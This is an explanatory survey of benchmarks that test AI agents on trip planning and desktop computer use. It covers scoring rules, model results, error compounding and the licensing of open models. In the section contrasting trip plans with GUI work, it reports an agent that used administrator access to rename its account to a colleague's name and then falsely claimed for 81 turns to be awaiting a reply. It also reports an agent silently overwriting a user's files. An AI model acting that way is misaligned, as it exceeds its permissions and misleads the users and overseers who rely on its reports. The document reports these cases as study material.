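# Open-source AI agents on multi-step tasks: how trip planning and computer use are tested, and what the tests show

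## What an agent is and what these tasks ask of it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. In each round, the model receives an observation, chooses an action and receives the result. The loop continues until the model stops or reaches its limit. An agent acts directly on search services, files, web pages and desktop computers, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text for a person to act on. A single request may take hundreds of rounds.

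Agents are now commonly tested on planning a trip within a budget and on operating ordinary software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use with a mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. Agents built on models that anyone can download now attempt both. Researchers score them with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent did what the user asked.

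### Two short runs

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models interact with the software around them, describes a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. A tool call is one request to a function, such as a flight search, a mouse click or a shell command.

In an invented example, a user asks for a three-day trip to Denver for two people, flying from Chicago, for at most $900. The model has no current fares, so it first runs a flight search for those cities and dates. The results come back as text, and the model picks an outbound flight at $130 a person and a return at $150, for a total of $560. It then searches for hotels and finds a room at $150 a night, or $300 for two nights. The model adds up the costs and finds that only $40 is left for three days of meals. It goes back to the flight results and switches to a dawn outbound flight at $70 a person,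 which leaves $160 for meals. The main reason for using a loop is that it lets the model revise an earlier choice when a later result makes that choice look bad.

In a GUI run, the observation is usually a screenshot. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong et al., 2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, gives the example of a user who wants to join a Zoom meeting under the name Jack. The model receives a screenshot and writes a short thought: press "Join", enter the meeting number and the name, and press "Join" again. Its first action is a click at a point 100 pixels across and 700 down. It should start typing only after a new screenshot shows that the form has opened. Turning "press Join" into the right coordinates is called grounding. Some agents also receive an accessibility tree, a structured text list of the elements on the screen with their roles and names, which makes the target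 easier to find.

### Model, harness and the word "open"

The model only produces text. Separate software, called a harness or scaffold, runs the flight search, moves the mouse, takes the next screenshot and controls how much of the earlier history stays in the model's input. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness. A benchmark score therefore measures the two together.

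Papers disagree about how much the harness contributes to an agent's success, and the measurements here come from coding tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a bug-fixing benchmark fell from 68% to 34% when only the harness changed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three open-weight models run through three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The harness accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The harness did affect token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one harness and 2.6 million under another.

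These results can be partly reconciled. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stay between 73.2% and 77.6%. Plausibly, a strong model does about equally well in any competent harness, but a badly matched harness can still halve its score. It is unclear whether this holds for trip planning and computer use, since more can go wrong in a harness for GUI work.

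The word "open" means different things for models and agents. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current example, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a size of 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An open-source agent has public harness code. One example is OpenClaw, which browses the web, manages files and operates desktop programs for its user. The model inside an open-source agent may be open-weight or closed.

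Papers, leaderboards and news reports blur the distinction between open-source and open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, described K3's terms as a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard permissive licence, but Moonshot AI published a custom one. Under it, a business that sells access to the model must first sign a separate agreement if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits the company with using the term "open weight" in its own materials.

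License terms differ even within one company. Anyone with up to $20 million in yearly revenue may use MiniMax's M3 model commercially with attribution and a one-time notice. Above that, MiniMax requires written authorization. According to ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, any commercial use of MiniMax's M2.7 model requires authorization. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported that Meta's small agent model Muse Glimmer has the permissive Apache 2.0 license. OpenCUA, a family of computer-use models, is more open still, because XLANG Lab released its training data, code and annotation tool along with the weights.

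Benchmark tables are also an unreliable guide to which models are open. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, compares Claude and GPT models with "leading open-source models". The only other models tested are MiniMax M3, Kimi 2.6 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, but Fireworks AI, which hosts the Qwen model, lists it as closed on its page *Qwen3.7 Plus*. Anyone who plans to run one of these models has to read the licence for that specific model and version.

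### What both kinds of task demand

A trip planner and a desktop agent need much the same abilities.

- Finding information that the request leaves out. The Denver request contained no fares. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, an expense claim needs employee details that the agent has to recover from an earlier report.
- Keeping many constraints in view. A traveller states a budget and dates, and takes for granted that nobody can be in two cities at once. An office task may fix a file format and a naming rule two hundred steps before they matter. Wang and colleagues recall that GPT-4 managed 0.6% on TravelPlanner, an early trip-planning benchmark, partly because it could not track several constraints together.
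- Acting precisely. A click slightly off target presses a different button. A flight search with the wrong date returns perfectly plausible flights for the wrong day.
- Noticing change. A fare can sell out between the search and the decision, and a colleague's message can alter the budget halfway through a purchase order.
- Checking the result. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Human annotators might draw the lines elsewhere, but the gap is wide.
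- Knowing when to ask the user. Some requests lack a fact that only the user has, or contain two that conflict. A guess finishes sooner and leaves a form that looks complete.

Trip planning and computer use differ in what the agent leaves behind. In these tests, a trip plan is a document. The agent can search any number of times without altering anything, and a checker, the program that decides whether the task was done, reads only the finished itinerary. Until then, the agent can fix a mistake by rewriting one line.

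An agent working through a GUI changes the machine as it goes, so the checker inspects the files, records and settings at the end. Some of those changes never appear on the screen. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a folder as asked but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where some code was. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. If only its written answer were checked, the failure would be a missing answer, but the agent also left an account with the wrong name, a change nobody had asked for. A test database can be restored to its starting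 state, but some changes, such as sending a message, cannot be undone. The distinction between planning trips and using a computer disappears once a travel agent is allowed to book, since a payment also changes the state of a system.

### Why long tasks are hard, and where the simple arithmetic fails

If a task needs *N* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*N*. At 98% reliability per step, all the steps succeed about 55% of the time in a 30-step task (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55) and about 0.2% of the time in a 318-step task (0.98^318 ≈ 0.002). These lengths come from OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks on which agents need about 30 tool calls per task, and *OSWORLD 2.0*, on which Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318.

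By the same formula, the chance of success drops to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. That gives 34 steps at 98% reliability, 69 at 99% and about 346 at 99.8%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that seemingly negligible gains in single-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model finishes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, its chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. The model fitted data from the research organisation METR on 170 software, research and reasoning tasks reasonably well.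 It implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25.

Ord no longer claims that the failure rate is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his later conclusion that the rate declines as a task goes on, but objects that the data cannot establish this either. If each task has its own constant failure rate, but some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the harder ones account for most of the early failures. The tasks that remain are mostly easier, so the overall failure rate appears to decline.

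Repeated runs confirm that the independence assumption is the weak point. When METR ran the same agent on the same task several times, 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures. Independent runs would have given about 60%, according to an analysis that Zhao cites. If a 2% error rate were spread evenly over all steps, an agent would almost never complete a 318-step task. With the same average error rate, but all the errors in one task in fifty that the agent gets wrong from start to finish, it would complete 98% of tasks at any length.

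Dependence between steps can also do harm. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao doubled the number of steps in a task and compared accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy on these shared steps was lower in the longer version every time, so step reliability measured on short tasks will overstate an agent's reliability on long ones. Errors also tend to come in runs. Wang and colleagues cite an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit, though harder tasks may account for some of that drop.

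*p*^*N* also leaves out recovery. Wang and colleagues illustrate its value with a small model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of causing the run to fail. With no recovery, about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without failing. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an existing error, about six in ten do.

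Agents are still poor at recovering from their own errors. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, collected 619 failed desktop runs by six models, replayed each to a point at or after the decisive error, and let the same model continue without any hint. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 24% of cases, GPT 5.5 in 22% and Kimi K3 in 12%, while the three other open-weight models each recovered in under 5%. Errors of perception and planning typically went unnoticed for 17 steps. The harness kept only the last 20 screenshots, and no model recovered from an error made 25 steps earlier.

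These figures probably understate recovery in general, because the sample contains only errors that the agent had failed to undo the first time. But *ReflectPO* (2026), which was not limited to failed runs, reports that the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B later corrected only about 19% of its wrong steps in tool-use conversations. Bang and colleagues found that agents on OSWorld rarely returned to a sound state unprompted, but recovered more than ten times as often when given an explicit instruction and a state to return to.

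*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats independent compounding only as a useful null model, which seems right. The 0.2% is not a forecast, because some of the 318 steps are repairs or detours that a better agent would not need, and real runs tend either to go well or to go completely wrong.

### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how well open agents handle these demands. Closed test environments give every agent the same fixed, resettable copy of data or software, so they can show which agent meets more of a task's requirements. Live computer environments put the agent on a working desktop and show whether its clicks and keystrokes leave the machine in the right state. Training experiments change one factor at a time, such as the example runs a model learns from, and can show what raised a score. Benchmark audits re-examine the checkers and show how far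 a score reflects work the agent actually did. Safety tests add a harmful request, a hidden instruction or an opportunity for damage to similar tasks, and show what else an agent does while working on them. Records of agents in use show what people hand over to them and what goes wrong outside test conditions.

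## Trip planning in closed test environments with rule-based scoring

A closed test environment for trip planning uses a fixed database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, so the checker can look up every hotel and flight in a finished plan. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this kind of test, and later travel benchmarks still use it as a point of comparison.

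### TravelPlanner

TravelPlanner contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Its six tools search for cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation across almost four million records, about 99% of them flights. The agent also has a notebook tool for saving information it will need later, because the raw search results would otherwise fill up the model's input.

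To write each request, Xie and colleagues randomly chose a departure city, a destination and dates, added requirements, and had GPT-4 turn the result into ordinary English. A three-day trip covers one city. For longer trips, the request names only a state, and the agent has to pick two or three cities in it that connect sensibly. The easiest requests involve one person with a budget, while the harder ones can involve up to eight people and several requirements. Twenty graduate students then wrote a valid plan for each request, spending about 12 minutes on each, so every request has at least one solution. Xie and colleagues reset each budget based on the cost of that plan, because a generous budget would have made the task too easy.

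The request itself states the hard constraints. These come in five types: the budget, house rules for the room (pets or smoking, for example), the type of room, the cuisine, and a ban on either flying or driving. The commonsense constraints go unstated, but a usable plan has to meet them anyway. There are eight:

- Everything in the plan exists in the database.
- No key information is missing, such as a place to sleep.
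- Each day's activities are in that day's city.
- The route between cities makes sense.
- No restaurant appears twice.
- No attraction appears twice.
- The means of transport do not conflict, as they would if the traveller drove out in their own car and flew on from there.
- The stay is at least as long as the accommodation's minimum.

An agent can take at most 30 steps. If it gets stuck in a loop or runs out of steps, it delivers no plan and fails. If it delivers a plan, GPT-4-Turbo converts the prose into fixed fields, and a script checks them. A mistake in that conversion would count as the agent's mistake.

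### How partial and whole-plan scores come apart

Suppose that *n* constraints of one kind apply to a plan and the plan meets *k* of them. Xie and colleagues compute the first two of these rates separately for commonsense and hard constraints:

- Micro pass rate = (sum of *k* over all plans) / (sum of *n* over all plans)
- Macro pass rate = (number of plans with *k* = *n*) / (number of plans)
- Final pass rate = (number of plans that meet every constraint of both kinds) / (number of plans)

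The micro pass rate is the average share of requirements met, so it gives partial credit. The final pass rate is the share of tasks in which every requirement was met.

If an agent writes ten plans that each break one of the eight commonsense rules, it meets 70 of 80 constraints, so its micro pass rate is 87.5% and its macro pass rate is 0%. If a second agent also has ten breaches in ten plans, but with eight in one plan and two in another, its micro rate is still 87.5% but its macro rate is 80%. A traveller would much prefer the second agent, but only the macro rate reflects the difference.

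Real results show the same gap. When GPT-4-Turbo was given all the necessary information, it met 80.6% of commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. If breaches were independent, multiplying the pass rates for the eight constraints would predict about 12%. So most of the drop comes from each plan having eight chances to fail. The constraints on minimum stay and conflicting transport accounted for much of the failure.

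### Searching for facts and planning with them

In the full version of TravelPlanner, one of its two modes, the agent has to find its own information and then write the plan. GPT-4-Turbo had a final pass rate of 0.6%, or six correct plans for the 1,000 test requests, and the other four models produced no correct plans. Of the two open-weight models tested, Mistral-7B delivered a plan of any kind for 7% of requests and Mixtral for 51%.

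In the second mode, Xie and colleagues chose the cities in advance and gave the model the relevant records, so it only had to plan. GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate rose to 4.4%. Much of the improvement came from inventing fewer details. About three quarters of its plans used only items in the database, compared with about a third when it had to search for the records itself. In that earlier mode it searched too little, saving an average of 0.8 flight searches to its notebook on seven-day trips, when the students' plans needed four.

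When the model was given the records instead of searching for itself, the share of its plans that met the minimum-stay rule fell from 46–51% to 29–37%. More plans stayed within budget, but still at most 37% at any difficulty level. Both rules depend on several decisions at once, which is presumably why a list of facts was not enough. A program that always picked the cheapest option met all the hard constraints in 31.8% of plans, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo, but none of the program's plans passed every commonsense rule.

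The 0.6% figure comes from a model several generations old, and some of the failures were rather specific to the set-up. For instance, the database covers 2022, and agents kept searching with the wrong dates until they gave up. Researchers have since trained models on TravelPlanner, and systems that pass the constraints to a conventional solver score far higher.

### DeepPlanning and the minute-by-minute schedule

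TravelPlanner has no rule about opening hours, so an itinerary can pass even if the travellers would reach a museum after it closes. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, requires a schedule that accounts for every minute of the day. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and in English. The agent has nine tools and can make up to 400 tool calls. Each task's database holds an average of 7,708 records, which the Qwen team collected from real travel and map services for popular Chinese cities. The other half of the benchmark tests shopping, and some published scores average the two halves.

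One sample plan is for three people travelling from Hefei to Nanjing for two days. They catch a train at 06:19, arrive at 07:14, have half an hour to leave the station, and then take a 12-minute car ride to the hotel for 31 yuan. The next morning they reach the Nanjing Museum at 08:37 and wait 23 minutes for it to open. The plan ends with an itemised total of 2,923 yuan. If the museum opened an hour later, lunch and the afternoon visit would have to move, which could leave little time to catch the 17:48 train home.

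The Qwen team builds each task backwards, starting with a departure city, a destination and a date from the database. It then adds personal wishes, such as a flight after 7:00 or the highest-rated restaurant nearby. It also adds obstacles that the request does not mention and that the agent can discover only by searching. For example, a key attraction may be closed on the planned day, or a flight may have only two seats left for a party of four. The team then adjusts the database until exactly one best solution remains. Finally, a language model turns the task into a conversational request, and human experts check that the request is clear and that the solution can be reached.

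This procedure guarantees that every task is solvable but not easy. The travel checker uses another language model, Qwen-Plus, to parse the agent's itinerary into fields, then applies rules to those fields rather than comparing the itinerary with the one best solution. The commonsense rules consist of 21 checkpoints in eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Route consistency | Correct number of days; trip returns to its start; no missing links between cities |
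| Sandbox compliance | Hotels, attractions, restaurants and transport all exist in the database |
| Itinerary structure | Hotel identifiable; day ends at the hotel; essential meals included; essential attractions included |
| Time feasibility | No overlaps; reasonable transfer times |
| Business hours | Attractions open; restaurants open; no visits on closing days |
| Duration | Reasonable time at attractions; reasonable time for meals |
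| Cost calculation | Total adds up correctly |
| Variety | Different meals; different attractions |

DeepPlanning's commonsense score is divided equally among eight dimensions, and a plan gets credit for a dimension only if it passes all of that dimension's checkpoints. The personalized score is 1 if the plan meets every requirement in the request and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two. Case accuracy, the measure of binary completion, counts a plan only if both scores are perfect.

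A plan that meets seven of the eight dimensions and every personal wish therefore has a commonsense score of 0.875, a composite score of (0.875 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.94 and a case accuracy of 0. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real itinerary with this composite score that failed because it scheduled one attraction twice.

Both measures weigh some errors oddly. Case accuracy treats a repeated attraction, which a traveller could fix in a minute, the same as a missed train home. The composite score puts heavy weight on the traveller's wishes. Missing a single wish lowers the score by half, eight times as much as failing a whole commonsense dimension. A plan with a perfect schedule gets 0.5 if its hotel is one star too low, while a plan with two activities at the same time can get 0.94.

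### Which models produce a correct plan

Zhang and colleagues ran each model four times on every task. Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page has a leaderboard with more models, updated in March 2026. The update corrected some shopping tasks but did not change the travel tasks, so travel scores from before and after it are comparable. Xiao and colleagues added smaller models in September. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

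| Model | Weights | Composite score | Case accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6-Opus | Closed | 83.2% | 61.5% | Qwen |
| GPT-5.2-high | Closed | 85.8% | 35.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus, without thinking | Hosted service | 81.6% | 26.3% | Qwen |
| Claude-4.5-Opus, thinking | Closed | 75.1% | 22.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | Closed | 62.8% | 13.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
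| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 74.2% | 10.4% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 68.3% | 7.1% | Xiao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | Open | 41.2% | 0.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | Open | 45.8% | 0.4% | Qwen |
| GLM-5, thinking | Open | 43.3% | 0.4% | Qwen |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Open | 38.9% | 0.0% | Zhang and colleagues |

Qwen3-Max is closed, although Alibaba has released many open models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, a news report, notes that the top Qwen models had been closed since late 2025. That leaves DeepSeek-V3.2 as the best open-weight model in the January results, with about seven correct plans in 960 runs (0.7%). Openness doesn't fully explain the low score, since Google's closed Gemini-3-Pro-Preview also scored 0.7% and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off scored 0.4%.

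By September, open models were doing better. Qwen3.6-27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, produced a correct plan in 10.4% of cases with an ordinary loop of reasoning and tool calls. Xiao and colleagues then added a search method that completes several alternative itineraries, scores each one and keeps the best, reusing what it has learned about combinations such as a particular flight with a particular hotel. This raised case accuracy to 33.8%, close to GPT-5.2-high's result without search. Simply having the model revise its attempts in response to feedback gave 21.7%. This kind of search works because nothing is booked until the end, so an agent can abandon a bad itinerary and lose only computing time.

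The Qwen models' lead over other open models is somewhat suspect because the Qwen team wrote the benchmark, a Qwen model parses the answers, and the tasks were public before Qwen3.6 appeared. Familiarity with the format could explain part of the gap, though there is no direct evidence that it does.

Choosing between the top two models by composite score would favor the one that produces fewer correct plans. GPT-5.2-high beats Claude-4.6-Opus on commonsense (88.5% to 86.1%) and on personal wishes (83.3% to 80.3%), but Claude gets far more plans entirely right. Every correct plan scores 100% on commonsense, so the failed plans must average about 82% for GPT-5.2-high and 64% for Claude-4.6-Opus. Claude fails less often, but its failed plans contain more commonsense errors on average.

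Overall benchmark scores are even less informative about trip planning, because they average it with shopping. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking has an overall accuracy of 27.4% on the March leaderboard, but it scores 54.0% on shopping and 0.7% on travel.

These results don't show how well the newest open models plan trips. Qwen released Qwen3.8, its first open Max-class model, in August 2026, but the benchmark table published with it omits DeepPlanning. Claude Opus's DeepPlanning score rose from 22.7% to 61.5% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, so a predecessor's score doesn't reliably predict a new model's.

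*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a different closed environment to test 15 agents, including a more recent closed model, GPT-5.6, on 800 tasks built from synthetic records. Agents submit their plans in a structured form, so no language model is needed to parse them. In 267 of the tasks, no valid plan is possible, and the agent must refuse and give the correct reason. On the 533 solvable tasks, GPT-5.6 got 46.2% of plans entirely right, while the median agent got 6.6%.

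GPT-5.6 failed mostly on needs that the traveller had not stated. It met these needs in 46.3% of the tasks where they applied, and passed every other dimension at least 86.7% of the time. TREK defines these needs with a table of the facilities required by each of 13 types of traveller, including elderly people and families with children. A human-verified reference plan gets full marks on every task, which shows that the table's requirements can be met. Qi and colleagues conclude that any shortfall must be the agent's fault, but this goes too far, because a thoughtful planner might reasonably choose different facilities for an elderly couple from those in the table.

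### What goes wrong in a failed plan

Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed travel runs by Claude-4.5-Opus with thinking. A run could contain several errors. The most common problem, with 101 errors, was that the parts of a plan did not fit together. Activities overlapped, one day did not follow from the last, or the travellers ate at the same type of restaurant throughout the trip.

In another 86 errors, the agent broke implicit constraints, which it could have noticed in its own search results. For example, it might book four people onto a flight with two seats left. Violations of explicit wishes, such as a request for a three-star hotel, form a separate category. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents find implicit constraints harder to detect than explicit ones.

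Some errors began earlier, when agents failed to look up information. They often didn't check the travel time between two places, especially as the number of attractions grew. Each check takes several calls because the agent first needs the coordinates of both places. In other runs, the agent found the right fact but copied it incorrectly, for example listing a 100-yuan ticket at 150 yuan.

These errors come from Claude, a strong closed model that nearly always delivers a plan. Small open models often fail to deliver one. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-4B delivered a plan in only 55% of the held-out tasks. Claude's error counts are therefore weak evidence of where a small model needs help.

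The composite scores of all three models that Zhang and colleagues compared fell as trips grew from two days to seven. Plans were generally better when models searched more, and GPT-5.2-high made about 224 tool calls per task. But Claude-4.5-Opus did better with thinking than without, while making slightly fewer calls (73 instead of 80), so the number of calls is at best a rough sign of how carefully a model plans.

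### What a fixed database leaves out

The Nanjing itinerary has the travellers checking in to their hotel at 07:56, when few hotels would have a room ready. A checker can only test what has been written as a rule, and no checkpoint covers check-in times. The hotel records do not contain them either.

Taste is especially hard to express as rules. DeepPlanning can check that the restaurants differ and that lunch lasts between one and two hours, but not whether three people celebrating a birthday would enjoy a day that starts with a 06:19 train. Two plans with perfect scores count equally toward case accuracy, even if one would be much more pleasant than the other.

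Prices and availability also stay fixed during a task. DeepPlanning can limit a flight to two remaining seats, but those seats will still be available after 200 tool calls. An agent can therefore take an hour to compare hotels without penalty, and it has nothing to gain from checking a fare again before finalising the plan.

DeepPlanning's instructions also tell the agent that the request is complete and forbid it from asking questions. This makes the test repeatable but rules out the most natural response to an ambiguous request, which is to ask what the user meant. DeepPlanning acknowledges that its synthetic requests may differ from what real users ask for, and other benchmarks start from real requests. People planning a trip often work out what they want only after seeing a first draft, but these tests give them no chance to ask for changes.

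## Trip planning with real data, live conversation and judged quality

In TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning, the agent starts with a complete, machine-written request and a tidy database. Researchers have since removed these simplifications, usually one at a time, by collecting requests from real people, moving the facts onto web pages, and simulating users who change their minds. They have also tried to score plans on matters of taste.

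### Requests that people wrote themselves

*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used questionnaires to collect 1,154 requests for trips in ten Chinese cities. Some people wanted to reach Shanghai before 6 pm on the second day, or to keep their meals under 1,000 yuan. TravelPlanner's five types of hard constraint can't express either request.

Shao and colleagues therefore wrote a small programming language whose basic functions return an activity's cost, type or time, or the distance between two places. Each requirement becomes a short program. The program for meals adds up the cost of every breakfast, lunch and dinner in the plan and checks the total against 1,000. Softer preferences, such as seeing as many attractions as possible, become quantities for comparing plans.

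Working out what people mean is harder. "Local cuisine" refers to different dishes in Shanghai and Beijing, and a family that says its children can't eat spicy food has ruled out Sichuan restaurants without naming them. Of the formal statements for the 1,000 test requests, 78.4% contain something the agent has to infer in this way.

Language models working alone succeeded on 2.6% of ChinaTravel's human-written requests. A neuro-symbolic agent, in which a model translates the request into formal constraints and a conventional search program builds the plan, succeeded on 37.0%. A similar system had reached 97% on TravelPlanner's template-based requests. The difficulty of translating ordinary language probably explains much of the difference, although ChinaTravel's plans are also longer and more detailed.

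### Facts on web pages and in social-media posts

*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, has 150 scenarios for Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Each has between 10 and 23 constraints, many of them linked. For example, the gap between two activities must be long enough for the journey and any required early arrival, and the second activity must start at a time that is still bookable.

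Suppose a museum visit ends at 12:30, the next museum is 20 minutes away, and security there takes 15 minutes. The traveller can start at 13:05. If the tours leave at 13:00 and 16:00, the traveller misses the first and has to wait for the second, and dinner may have to move too. The ByteDance team blocked time slots until many tasks had only one valid itinerary.

The agent gets its facts from more than 2,000 web pages, which the tools return as either text or screenshots. GPT-5.2 met every timing constraint in 32.7% of tasks with text and 19.3% with screenshots. Five people with graduate-level education averaged 77.9% on a sample of 30 tasks.

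Misreading the pages explains only part of this. When the team gave the models all the timing facts in a structured list for 30 tasks with many fixed appointments, GPT-5.2's score stayed at 36.7%. Across the ten models tested with text, success fell from 36.3% on tasks with six or seven timing constraints to 3.4% on tasks with ten or eleven.

The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 14.0% with text, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 10.0%, although the paper states that open models score below 10%. The team did not test any open-weight models on the screenshots, so the results don't measure how well open models read booking pages.

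*LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a messier source of facts, roughly 200,000 posts and comments from the social network RedNote. Its environment covers about 10 square kilometres of a city and includes over 3,600 places. One example request asks for a venue with short-legged dogs and a popular lakeside sunset spot, both open on arrival, with as little driving as possible. The agent can get routes and opening hours from a map, but it may have to search the posts to learn which venue has the dogs.

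On the hardest trip-design tasks, GPT-5.4 came first with 28.6%. The open-weight models GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 scored 25.7%, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. There were only 35 such tasks, so GPT-5.4 produced just one more correct plan than each of these models. On the easier trip-design tasks, GLM-5.1 scored 73.6%, higher than every closed model.

Agents failed more often by missing evidence than by inventing it. At the highest difficulty level, they found an average of 64.6% of the information they needed. The requests are synthetic, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that real users may state their wishes less completely.

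### Users who change their minds or keep quiet

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIP-Bench*, had a language model play the traveller. Its instructions change as the conversation proceeds, over as many as 15 turns, and the agent may need more than 150 tool calls. Four sets of hard tasks each test a different kind of difficulty:

- The user makes many small changes over a long conversation.
- The user asks for something impossible and later withdraws the demand.
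- The user is vague, and clarifies only when the agent asks or gets something wrong.
- The user switches between two similar itineraries and may ask the agent to merge them.

Under strict scoring, a single violation fails the task. Loose scoring requires a feasible plan but allows up to two lapses in general planning and one broken user requirement. GPT-5.2 scored 18.5% strict and 45.0% loose. DeepSeek-V3.2 came second on both measures, with 10.5% and 40.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro. Under strict scoring, no model completed any task in which the user withdrew demands or expressed vague wishes.

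The conversation causes some of the failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 10 points higher on requirements that affect the whole plan, such as opening hours and the order of attractions, when it received all the requirements at once instead of through conversation. Conversation worked better for isolated requirements, such as a hotel's cancellation policy, where the agent could fix a mistake without changing the rest of the trip. *Trip+* (2026) extends this kind of test to travel conditions that change during the conversation.

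In TRIP-Bench, the user eventually reveals most wishes. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces TravelBench, which tests whether agents ask about them. Its requests come from the Chinese map service Amap. In 500 of the 1,100 tasks, the simulated user has a private profile of preferences that the agent can learn only by asking. The preferences come from anonymised user data, but a model invented details such as family structure.

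DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 82.8 out of 100 on these conversations, against 71.3 for GPT-5.1, the best closed model. It also led narrowly on the 500 tasks that need no questions.

### Requests that cannot be met

The other 100 TravelBench tasks lack a necessary tool, essential context or a clear aim. The agent passes if its first response tags the request as unsolvable. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 51.3% on these tasks. An earlier Kimi model, K2-0925, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 94.0% on unsolvable requests but 50.0 on conversations.

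Cheng and colleagues built this set only from requests that GPT-5.1, Qwen-Plus and another Qwen model had all labelled unsolvable. In the test, GPT-5.1 recognised only 80.0% of them and Qwen-Plus 83.7%. A model can evidently recognise an impossible task when asked to classify it but still attempt it when working as an agent.

TREK's impossible requests are impossible because of facts the agent can check, such as a named hotel that doesn't exist, a missing flight connection or a budget below the price of the cheapest possible trip. Qi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 91.0% of these requests for the right reason, and GPT-5.6 did so for 97.0%. DeepSeek's two results are compatible because discovering through a search that a flight is missing is different from noticing at the start that no available tool can do the job.

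### How to score a plan when no single answer is right

Two valid itineraries can differ greatly in quality. One way to measure the difference is to simulate the trip, as *TravelEval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. It estimates the wait at each attraction by multiplying a base time for that type of attraction by factors for the date and time of day, and it takes road distances from a map service. It evaluates each plan on 22 measures, including how much of the day the traveller spends at attractions.

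These measurements can conflict. Chen and colleagues wrote two conventional planning programs for comparison. The one that prioritised the budget kept to it in 92.2% of plans. The other prioritised the traveller's experience and scored higher on it, but kept to the budget in only 62.7% of plans. Language models without tools always kept to the budget in less than 40% of plans, although most of those tested were older models such as GPT-4o. The simulation can't determine how much extra spending a better day is worth.

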